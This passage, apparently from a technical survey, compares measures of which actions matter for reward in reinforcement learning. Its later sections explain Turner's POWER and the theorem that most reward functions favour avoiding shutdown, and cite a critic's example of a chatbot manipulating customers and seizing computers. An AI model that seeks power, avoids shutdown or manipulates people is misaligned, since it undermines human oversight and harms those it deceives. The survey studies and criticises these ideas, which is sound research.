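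IGPO needs a reliable estimate of the probability of success at every turn, which isn't always available. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) credits a reasoning step with the information it adds about the final answer. It notes that a step with almost no entropy can add almost no information, and treats such steps as redundant. This is the problem of the agent that never varies, since a model that always converts units correctly gets no credit for it, even though it would get the answer wrong if it skipped the conversion. *AgentBrew* (2026) also uses the chain rule to split information between actions, but the information is about which task the agent was doing rather than how well it did.

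### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, apply the same idea to whole policies. They pick a policy at random, run it, and ask how much the choice of policy reveals about the return. If Θ stands for the policy's parameters and G for the return, policy information capacity (PIC) is

I(G; Θ) = H(G) − H(G | Θ).

Policy information capacity (PIC) is high if different policies get different returns and each policy gets a similar return every time. It uses a fixed distribution over policies instead of the one that maximizes the mutual information, so it is not a channel capacity, despite its name.

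PIC doesn't distinguish good returns from bad ones. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the best policy the worst but leave PIC unchanged. Furuta and colleagues therefore define a second measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable. The probability of "yes" is exp((G − G_max)/η), where G_max is the highest possible return and η controls how quickly the probability falls as the return G decreases. They choose the η that gives the largest POIC.

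In a small environment, PIC was 0.087 when the reward was one step away, 0.064 at two steps and 0.050 at three, and POIC was almost the same. The main test used 12 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk, with 56,000 untrained policies sampled for each task and each policy run 1,000 times. It compared the results with the average score of many learning algorithms on the same task.

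POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with this average, compared with only 0.37 for the variance of the returns. PIC predicted the algorithms' scores less well. It was better at predicting the scores of randomly chosen policies, with a correlation of 0.40, but random search is not a good proxy for modern learning algorithms. In a further test on two tasks, both measures correlated with the performance of PPO, another standard learning algorithm, under 16 different reward functions. A designer could therefore use them to compare reward functions without training an agent on each.

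The correlation of 0.81 is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 12 tasks. Both measures also depend on the distribution of policies, and results from untrained policies may reveal little about the later stages of learning. Like empowerment, both measures give one total for the whole run, so they don't show which step mattered.

### How far ahead the agent must look

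Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure difficulty by how much lookahead a reward demands. Their measure comes from a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of the run, GORP

- tries every possible sequence of the next k actions
- finishes the run with random actions, m times for each sequence, and averages the returns
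- keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

With A possible actions and T steps, GORP takes about T²Aᵏm steps of experience. This equals T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

First-choice, last-choice and parity all have an effective horizon of 1, because it is enough to look one action ahead and try each action once. In record, with a reward only for 111, one try per action succeeds 47% of the time if GORP breaks ties at random. Two tries per action are enough, so the effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 2 = 2. When only one sequence is rewarded, the effective horizon grows roughly linearly with the length of the run. The measure shows how hard it is to find the right actions, but not whether the important ones come early or late, since first-choice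 and last-choice have the same value.

A larger k is necessary when random play makes the best action look worse than another. Suppose the agent first chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0.6 and one that leads to a room, where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. Random play in the room averages 0.5, so with k = 1 GORP takes the 0.6. With k = 2 it tries both actions in the room and finds the reward of 1.

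Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari games and other benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played randomly from then on. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments it solved, a bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best older bound.

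*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) links the effective horizon to action gaps. It replaces log_A m with log_A (1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap in value, across all states, between the best action and the best strictly worse action after k steps of lookahead. With two actions (A = 2) and returns between 0 and 1, a gap of ½ adds 2 to the effective horizon and a gap of 0.001 adds about 20, because the agent needs many more runs to detect a small difference. In more than half of the environments, looking one step ahead was still enough to get at least 95% of the best return when the environment repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time.

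### Why the arrival of reward is a poor guide

We can move reward in time without changing which policies are better, so a task isn't necessarily decided early just because most of its reward comes at the start.

Potential shaping does this by adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be 0 in terminal states, where a run ends. Suppose a run starts in state s, passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in sₙ. The shaping terms add

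[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s)

to the return. Everything between the first and last terms cancels. Since Φ(sₙ) = 0, every run from s changes by exactly −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. (In an endless run with γ < 1 and bounded Φ, the last term shrinks to 0.) It follows that for any policy

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

When we subtract one from the other, Φ(s) cancels, so the advantage stays the same. The optimal values shift in the same way, so the action gaps also stay the same.

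The visible rewards can change completely. In the next table, Φ is 1 after the first or second action if the memory holds a 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Environment and actions | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Action gaps, before and after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Last-choice, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Last-choice, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1 |

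First-choice looks late-decided with the original rewards, and last-choice looks early-decided with the shaped rewards, although an agent that then ends with 0 loses the reward it received earlier. Any measure that uses the timing of rewards to judge whether an outcome is decided early or late is therefore unsound, because it can give opposite answers for two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

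Two other changes preserve the ranking of policies. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution.

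| Measure | Shaping | Scaling by c | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the reward arrives | Changes | Same | Can change |
| Action gap | Same | Multiplied by c | Same |
| Information between action and return, given the state | Same | Same | Can change |
| PIC, with a fixed starting state | Same | Same | Can change |
| Effective horizon, in a deterministic environment | Same | Same | Same |

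Information can change even when no policy becomes better or worse. In the earlier choice between 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, the information falls from 1 bit to 0 if we redistribute the rewards so that the gamble gives 5 either way. The action gap fails only on scaling, which we can fix by dividing each gap by the sum of the gaps in the run.

The last row of the table needs explaining because Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon predicts how shaping affects learning. GORP compares runs that start in the same state, and exact shaping shifts all of their returns equally. Any predicted change must therefore come from potentials that aren't 0 when a run ends, or from the bounds used to estimate the effective horizon, which depend on the size of the values as well as the gaps between them. Across the 77 shaped rewards they tested, the correlation between predicted and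 actual changes was modest, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can still help real algorithms find the best one faster.

But a measure can be invariant without being useful. In *Joar questions*, an informal and undated set of notes, a mentor asks whether a proposed measure of how agentic a reward function is stays the same under these changes. The author replies that it does, mainly because its terms for curiosity and empowerment don't involve the reward. A measure that doesn't depend on the reward is automatically invariant, but it can't distinguish one reward function from another.

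### Standardising rewards

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC to measure how different two reward functions really are. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution, then divides by its overall size to remove scaling, and finally measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to pick a policy π and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average over next states s′ of

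R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′).

This average is exactly Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), so the standard form of a reward is its advantage function.

In last-choice, if π picks actions at random, the original reward becomes 0 at the first two steps and then ½ for a final 1 or −½ for a final 0. If we shape the reward and multiply it by 10, it becomes 0, 0 and then 5 or −5, and dividing by size removes the factor of 10. In first-choice, the ½ or −½ comes at the first step. The standardised rewards therefore show when the agent makes the decision that matters, which the raw rewards did not. The result still depends on π. In record, 111 gets ⅛, ¼ and ½ if π is random, but 0 at every step if π is optimal.

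The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If an agent switches to a policy whose expected return under the second reward is at least as high, its loss under the first reward, as a share of the full range of expected returns, is at most a constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures.

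In larger environments, sampling errors can be serious. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The ranking was still sensible, since the estimated distance was 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the reversed reward.

### The value of waiting to learn

When an agent faces an irreversible choice before it knows all the facts, economists call the extra value of waiting to learn more the quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that such a choice can look better than it is if we ignore what the agent might learn by waiting.

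Suppose a government can develop a valley now or preserve it. Developing is permanent and yields a reward of 5 now and 10 later. Preserving yields nothing now, but later the government can either develop for a reward of 10 or keep the valley, which will turn out to be worth 30 or 0 with equal probability.

If the government won't learn the valley's value before the second decision, keeping the valley then is worth 15 on average, while developing it is worth 10. Preserving it at the first decision is therefore worth 15, and the two first moves tie. If the government will learn the value, it keeps the valley when it is worth 30 and develops it when it is worth 0. Preserving is then worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20, and the quasi-option value is 20 − 15 = 5. The action gap for the first decision rises from 0 to 5 only because the government can react to what it learns. Closed-loop empowerment exceeds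 open-loop empowerment for the same reason, but the difference here is measured in reward instead of bits.

The advantage of preserving depends on development being permanent. If the government could undo development for free, developing now would yield 5 and still leave the later choice worth 20, so developing would be worth 5 more than preserving.

A positive quasi-option value doesn't always mean waiting is best. If the valley had only a 1-in-5 chance of being worth 30, preserving would be worth 10 without learning and 14 with it. The quasi-option value would be 4, but developing now would be worth 15.

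## Random rewards

The action gap depends on the reward function as well as the environment. In record, the first action has a gap of 1 if only the sequence 111 earns a reward, but a gap of 0 if every sequence earns the same reward. To isolate the environment's effect, we can draw many reward functions at random and average a measure over them. The simplest method draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Most of the calculations below use the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

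### POWER

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. To make it precise, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well an agent in a given state could do across many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

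Here rewards belong to states, E is the average over reward functions, and V∗(s) includes R(s), the reward for the current state. R(s) is subtracted because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns their sum into a weighted average. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The continuation policy is the optimal one for each reward function, as in AUP.

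Suppose the agent can move from s to any of k absorbing states. It picks the one with the highest reward, M, and receives M at every later step, so V∗(s) − R(s) = γM/(1 − γ) and POWER is the average of M. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so M averages k/(k + 1).

| Absorbing states to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
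| One-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.64 |

Going from 100 states to 200 would add another bit of empowerment but only 0.005 to POWER, because the best of 100 random rewards is already close to 1.

POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in a good state. Turner and colleagues compare two rooms with two states each. In one room the agent can stay in either state, so its POWER is 2/3. In the other it starts in a state where it can stay, but if it moves to the second state it must return at the next step. It can therefore collect the second state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is higher, which lowers its POWER to (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

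POWER is an average of values, so it doesn't measure how often an action is optimal. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of four, and the agent gets a reward only at the end. Each of the five states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal under 4/5 of reward functions. The POWER after going right is also 4/5, but this is a coincidence. If the left side had two final states, going right would be optimal under only 4/6 of reward functions, while the POWER after going right would still be 4/5. The share of reward functions that favour going right also depends on when the rewards arrive. If the agent received rewards along the way and had γ = 0, only the next state's reward would matter, and each side would be optimal under half of reward functions.

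The action that leads to less POWER can be optimal under most reward functions. Suppose each final state has a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. One action gives the agent a choice of two final states, and the other sends it to one of a thousand final states at random. With γ close to 1, the first action leads to a POWER of 1.99 and the second to a POWER of 1. But under 98% of reward functions, both states available after the first action have a reward of 0, while the expected reward of the second action is nearly always positive. As Turner and colleagues note, POWER reflects the mean of the optimal value, whereas the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

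This leaves it unclear which of the two actions better serves "most goals". In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports the dangerous form of the claim.

### Early and late actions under random rewards

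In record, suppose each of the eight final sequences has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the agent gets nothing before the end. At a step where each action leaves n final states within reach, let M and M′ be the best rewards on the two sides. The action gap is |M − M′|, which equals 2 max(M, M′) − M − M′. The larger of M and M′ is the best of 2n rewards, so the mean gap is

2 × [2n/(2n + 1) − n/(n + 1)] = 2n/((2n + 1)(n + 1)).

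With n = 4, 2 and 1 for the three steps, this gives 0.178, 0.267 and 0.333.

These averages apply when the agent reached the current state without regard to reward, for example by tossing coins. Along an optimal run, the best final state stays reachable, and the mean gaps are 0.178, 0.296 and 0.444. The last two gaps are larger than on a random path because the agent would be giving up the best of all eight rewards, not just the best of the few still reachable.

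We can also measure how much of the variance in the return comes from each action when the agent plays at random throughout. If two equally likely actions lead to average returns m and m′, the choice between them contributes (m − m′)²/4. The first action in record is a choice between two groups of four rewards. If a single reward has variance σ², an average of four has variance σ²/4, so the first action contributes σ²/8 on average. The second action is a choice between pairs and contributes σ²/4, and the third is a choice between single rewards and contributes σ²/2, so the shares are in the ratio 1:2:4.

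The table shows both measures for the four environments, along with POWER at the start and after each action. For POWER, the final states are absorbing and γ is close to 1. As before, only the last action matters in parity and last-choice.

| Environment | Mean action gaps | Shares of the variance | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 0.333, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Last-choice | 0, 0, 0.333 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2 |
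| Record | 0.178, 0.267, 0.333 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 8/9, 4/5, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Parity | 0, 0, 0.333 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2 |

In every row, POWER falls at each step by half the mean gap, because an action chosen without regard to reward is the worse of the two half the time.

Record gives each action 1 bit of credit for the final state, but random rewards put more weight on the last action. The first action permanently rules out four final states, but the four that remain usually include one nearly as valuable as the best of those lost. This effect grows quickly with the length of the run. With 20 actions, the first has a mean gap of about 0.000002 and about a millionth of the variance, while the last has a gap of 0.333 and just over half the variance. If the rewards are independent, an early action can therefore rule out half of all possible final states and make almost no difference to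 the reward.

### The symmetry theorem

Turner and colleagues extend the argument about the fork to every distribution of rewards. They consider all the versions of a reward function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states, and call this set the function's orbit. The fork has one final state on the left and four on the right. Suppose the state on the left has the highest reward. Swapping its reward with that of any state on the right gives a version in which going right is best. Each version in which going left is best can therefore be paired with one in which going right is best.

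The general theorem compares the options available from two states. Each option is a visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The options from state s contain a copy of those from s′ if we can swap some states in pairs so that every visit distribution available from s′ becomes one available from s. (Visit distributions from s′ that are never uniquely optimal don't need a match.) If so, then for every γ and every distribution of bounded rewards, at least as many versions of the distribution give s more POWER than s′ as give it less. The theorem also covers a single reward function, which counts as a distribution.

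Turner and colleagues also compare two actions a and a′ in the same state s, where the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. Each conclusion needs a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ under at least half of the versions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions in s, then for at least as many versions a is more likely to be optimal than a′ as the reverse.

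These conditions fit choices between paths that the agent can't undo, and Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be fairly common where actions are irreversible.

An exact copy is hard to find in practice, because a longer corridor to one of the rooms breaks the match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run, where the route no longer matters. It compares sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one state or going around a cycle. Suppose set D contains a copy of set D′, and any pattern outside both sets that could be uniquely best shares no states with them. Then optimal policies tend to end up in D rather than D′. They therefore tend not to end up in any given state if there are at least two others where the agent could stay. This applies to shutdown if it is a single state that the agent can never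 leave, so most versions of a reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

For independent random rewards, rearranging the rewards leaves the distribution unchanged, so the distribution has only one version. The theorem then implies that the state with more options has at least as much POWER. In the four environments, the two branches are always copies of each other, so the theorem gives no advantage to 0 or 1 at any step. A choice can have a large action gap even when neither option is better on average.

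### Agents that do not optimize

Few real agents are optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Let θ be whatever sets the agent's target, such as a reward function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-making procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single rearrangement that, applied to any θ under which the agent is more likely to end up in A than in B, makes it more likely to end up in B than in A.

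If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many versions of θ favour B as favour A. In the fork, n = 4. The share of 4/5 therefore also holds among the versions of any single reward function that gives the five final states different rewards, so it doesn't require independent random rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man, in which the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders, and death has each utility in two of them. The table gives the probability of death under five ways of choosing.

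| How the agent chooses | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, with probability proportional to e^utility | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

Even an agent that tries to get the worst outcome survives in four of the six versions, because only one of the three outcomes is death. The tendency can be weak, however. The agent with a threshold of 3 favours survival in two versions and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say that all of the first four rules strictly favour survival in two-thirds of the versions, but the correct figure for this agent is one-third. The theorem still holds, because the agent favours survival in two versions and death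 in none.

An agent isn't retargetable if it always does the same thing or lacks the skill to reach other outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable because they can find more of the available outcomes.

The result also depends on whether we rearrange the rewards for immediate actions or for later outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that picks the immediate action with the highest reward tends, by four to one, to do something other than climb down. But if every other action led to death, an agent with rewards for later outcomes would tend to climb down, since more outcomes are available to a living player.

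Turner later criticized the 2021 paper in his post introducing a newer one, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*. He wrote that the older paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what an agent tries to maximize. Reward changes how an agent behaves during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something else. Retargetability avoids part of this problem because θ can be any setting that changes what the agent does.

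### Does the result depend on how we draw the states?

All of these results count states, so they depend on what we treat as a separate state. For example, if a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and we include the blog in the state, two different action sequences can never lead to the same state. The MDP becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Under independent random rewards, every state in this tree has the same POWER and no action tends to be better than another, even though adding the blog to the model changes nothing else about the student's life.

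Record is a short tree of this kind. If we add a log of the agent's actions to first-choice, the final states become the eight sequences of record, and the first action's share of the variance falls from 1 to 1/7. The share falls because a reward function can now give different rewards to 100 and 111, which lead to the same final state in first-choice.

Turner replies that the agent's architecture determines what it observes and which actions it can take, and the environment's dynamics determine which state follows which, so we aren't free to draw the states however we like. For example, he treats the number of "game over" states in Pac-Man as a fact about how the agent encodes the game. "Game over" would be an astronomical number of states that look alike only if a reward function could distinguish between them all, and in the usual encoding it can't.

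This answers the objection that we can make the theorem give any result we want for a given agent. But a designer still has to choose an architecture, and different architectures can lead to different tendencies in the same environment. Turner accepts this. To predict how future agents will behave, he would start with beliefs about which architectures people will build, then consider which rewards each is likely to have.

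This concession applies to a chatbot whose state is the full text written so far. If it can keep writing whatever happens in the outside world, its states form a tree, and Turner agrees that its optimal policies have no general tendency to seek power. A critic objected that if the chatbot's reward is the money a customer pays, the best message might be one that manipulates the customer and takes control of other computers. Turner answered that this example concerns only one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most of them. He is right about the definition, but the lack of a general tendency is little comfort if the agent's actual reward function happens to reward taking control.

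In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a problem that fixing the model doesn't solve, because he changes the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of all the others, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For example, suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and four other final states, with independent random rewards. Shutdown is best under 20% of reward functions. If we replace it with 96 ways to count sheep, the agent goes to Dreamland under 96% of them.

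Thorstad argues that either response to Dreamland has a problem. If agents would go there, designers can easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

He also questions the step from avoiding shutdown to harming people. An agent with high POWER is well placed to pursue its goals, but those goals might be to help people or to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

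### Randomly drawn desires

Some of these difficulties come from the MDP. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies random goals using decision theory instead. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. Her desires assign a number to each world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, and she picks the act with the highest expected value. A world includes the act she chose, so different acts never lead to the same world, and she can care about what she does as well as about the results.

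Gallow calls Sia's desires "sampled randomly" if the number for each world has the same mean, is distributed symmetrically around that mean, and is independent of the numbers for other worlds. He proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. In a one-off decision with n acts, she picks any particular one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. The probability is at most 50%, because to pick an act she must prefer it to each of the others, and she prefers it to any given one of them half the time.

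Random rewards can still make some acts more likely than others. Gallow finds three such biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. He assumes that the worlds' values have identical normal distributions with standard deviation σ. The expected value of an act then has standard deviation σ√ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability of world W given the act. This is σ if the act leads to one world for certain, but only 0.71σ if two worlds are equally likely. Averaging over worlds makes an act less likely to be very good or very bad, for the same reason that the first action in record has a small share of the variance. If Sia chooses between one certain act and two even gambles, she picks the certain act 37% of the time and each gamble 32% of the time. In Gallow's own example, three acts of differing uncertainty have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

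Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for up to five days. Each day she can take the prize or wait, but she must take the fifth if she gets that far. If her desires for the five prizes are independent and identically distributed, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This has the same structure as the fork where one branch leads to one final state and the other to four, with days in place of rooms. Gallow considers both resolute agents, which pick a complete plan at the start and stick to it, and sophisticated agents, which predict their later choices and pick the best first step accordingly. Both make the same choice here, although they can differ in other cases.

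Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, but she could first change her desires in a way that would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever option she now likes better. If she changes them, she gets a world in which she has new desires and chooses a. She compares the larger of two random numbers with a third, so if all three have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This assumes that she judges both futures by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

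Gallow considers these biases weak evidence that a superintelligence would be dangerous. A choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely, and he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving technology. A preference for more choices is also not the same as a preference for survival. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. Because the safe option leaves her no further choices, she is more likely to play if her desires are random.

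Critics objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts addresses the wrong question. They argued that any two complete plans may be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all plans begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology. The relevant question is then how many plans share that step, as in the example with five prizes. Gallow answered that he wanted to prove things about every possible decision, not one chosen example. He also said he wasn't confident about what random desires would favour in a critic's example where early gains in power give more control later.

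His caution is reasonable because, as Gallow pointed out, having more plans and leaving less to chance can favor different choices. Suppose Sia can go left to choose between two certain prizes, or right to choose between four plans. If the four plans also have certain outcomes, going right is best 67% of the time. But if each plan spreads its probability over a huge number of worlds, its expected value is almost exactly average. Going left is then best whenever either of its prizes is above average, which happens 75% of the time.

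### Are all permutations equally likely?

Gallow told his critics that they could most naturally object to his distribution of desires, and asked which one they would use instead. The same question applies to the symmetry theorem. The theorem holds for every distribution of rewards, but "most" counts each permuted version equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than assign rewards to states at random, although Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage seeking power.

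In Thorstad's version of the objection, an agent acts on the values it has, so learning what it would do with permuted values doesn't tell us much about its behaviour. The permutations would be informative if slightly different training could easily have produced any of them, but the theorem doesn't address whether it could.

Simplicity is one reason to doubt that all permutations are equally likely. A short rule such as "avoid the ghost" gives the same reward to many similar states, and most ways of shuffling those rewards would produce a list with no short description. In the fork, suppose the four final states on the right are so similar that they always have the same reward. There are then only two rewards to compare, and going right is strictly better half the time instead of 4/5 of the time. The theorem still holds, because it considers all five versions of this distribution, which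 differ in which state has a reward of its own. Only the original version gives the similar states the same reward, and in that version left and right are equally likely to be optimal. In the other four, the state on the left shares its reward with three on the right, so going right is always optimal.

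## Structured rewards compared with random ones

People usually write reward functions that reward a single goal or a score that adds up over the run, and rarely write random ones. This structure changes which actions matter. We can isolate its effect by keeping the record environment fixed and changing only the reward for each final sequence.

### Four rewards in the record environment

In the table, the agent picks every action by a fair coin toss. The mean action gap at each step is the average over all states the agent can be in at that step.

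| Reward for the final sequence | In-order information about the return, in bits | Shares of the variance | Mean action gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 111, otherwise 0 | 0.138, 0.156, 0.250 | 14%, 29%, 57% | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 4A₁ + 2A₂ + A₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 4, 2, 1 |
| The numbers 0 to 7 in random order | 1, 1, 1 | 14%, 29%, 57% | 1.6, 2.4, 3 |
| A₁ + A₂ + A₃ | 0.311, 0.500, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1, 1, 1 |

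In the first row, the agent starts with a 1-in-8 chance of the reward, so the uncertainty about the return is 0.544 bits. Opening with 0 removes all of this uncertainty. Opening with 1 raises the chance of the reward to 1 in 4 and the uncertainty to 0.811 bits. The average uncertainty after the first action is 0.406 bits, which is 0.138 bits less than at the start, so the first action's credit is 0.138 bits. The same calculation gives 0.156 bits for the second action and 0.250 bits for the third.

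The mean action gap, by contrast, shrinks with each step. Choosing 0 first always loses the whole reward, so the first gap is 1. By the second step, half of the runs have already lost the reward and further actions make no difference in them, so the mean gap is 0.5. By the third step, only a quarter of the runs can still win, so the mean gap is 0.25. The last action therefore matters least by the action gap, although it matters most by the information and the variance.

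Part of the disagreement comes from the continuation policy. If later play is random, opening with 1 raises the expected return by only ¼, because two more random actions must still turn out right. The second action makes a difference of ½ in half of the runs, and the third a difference of 1 in a quarter of them. The mean difference is then ¼ at every step, so random continuation alone turns a falling sequence into a flat one. The variance averages the squares of these differences, which gives more weight to rare large differences than to common small ones. These averages are 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, a ratio of 1:2:4.

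In the second row, the continuation policy makes no difference, because each action adds a fixed amount to the return whatever the agent does later. The measures disagree here because information doesn't depend on the size of an action's effect. All eight sequences have different returns, so the return determines every action, and each action gets 1 bit even though the first adds four times as much as the last.

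Actions of equal value can also differ in information. In the last row, each 1 adds 1 to the return, but the in-order credits rise from 0.311 bits to 1 bit. An observer who knows only the first action can't predict the sum well, because two coin tosses remain. Once the observer knows the first two actions, the sum determines the third.

### Sparsity and arrangement

The second and third rows of the table contain the same eight rewards in different arrangements. Shuffling the rewards reduces the first action's share of the variance from 76% to an average of 14%. For any reward function that isn't constant, the average over all arrangements splits the variance 1:2:4, the same ratio as for independent random rewards. This is because the squared difference between the averages of two shuffled groups of n rewards is, on average, proportional to 1/n. An average split other than 1:2:4 is therefore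 evidence of a pattern in how the rewards are arranged.

A single rewarded sequence can't show such a pattern, since every arrangement of it has the same 1:2:4 split. But sparsity strongly affects the action gaps even when the arrangement is random. Suppose some of the eight final states, chosen at random, have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0.

| Final states with a reward of 1 | Mean action gaps |
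|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.64, 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.40, 0.57 |

When only one state is rewarded, the first action can make the reward unreachable. When four are rewarded, the first action matters only if all four are on the same side, which happens in one of every 35 arrangements. As rewarded states become more common, the most important action shifts from the first to the last.

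The contrast is greater in longer runs. With 20 actions and a single rewarded sequence, the first action has a gap of 1 and the last has a mean gap of about 0.000002. With independent uniform rewards, the first action has a mean gap of about 0.000002. Whether an early irreversible choice greatly reduces the achievable reward therefore depends at least as much on how rare good outcomes are as on how many outcomes the choice rules out.

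### Policies that look as if they have a goal

We can also start with a policy and ask whether some reward function would explain it. Merely finding one proves nothing, because any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for everything else. Researchers proposed a stricter test in 2024. They define the coherence of a policy as

probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for an optimal policy / probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random.

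If several policies are optimal for the same reward function, one of them is chosen at random when calculating the numerator. A coherence above 1 means the policy is more common among optimal policies than among random ones.

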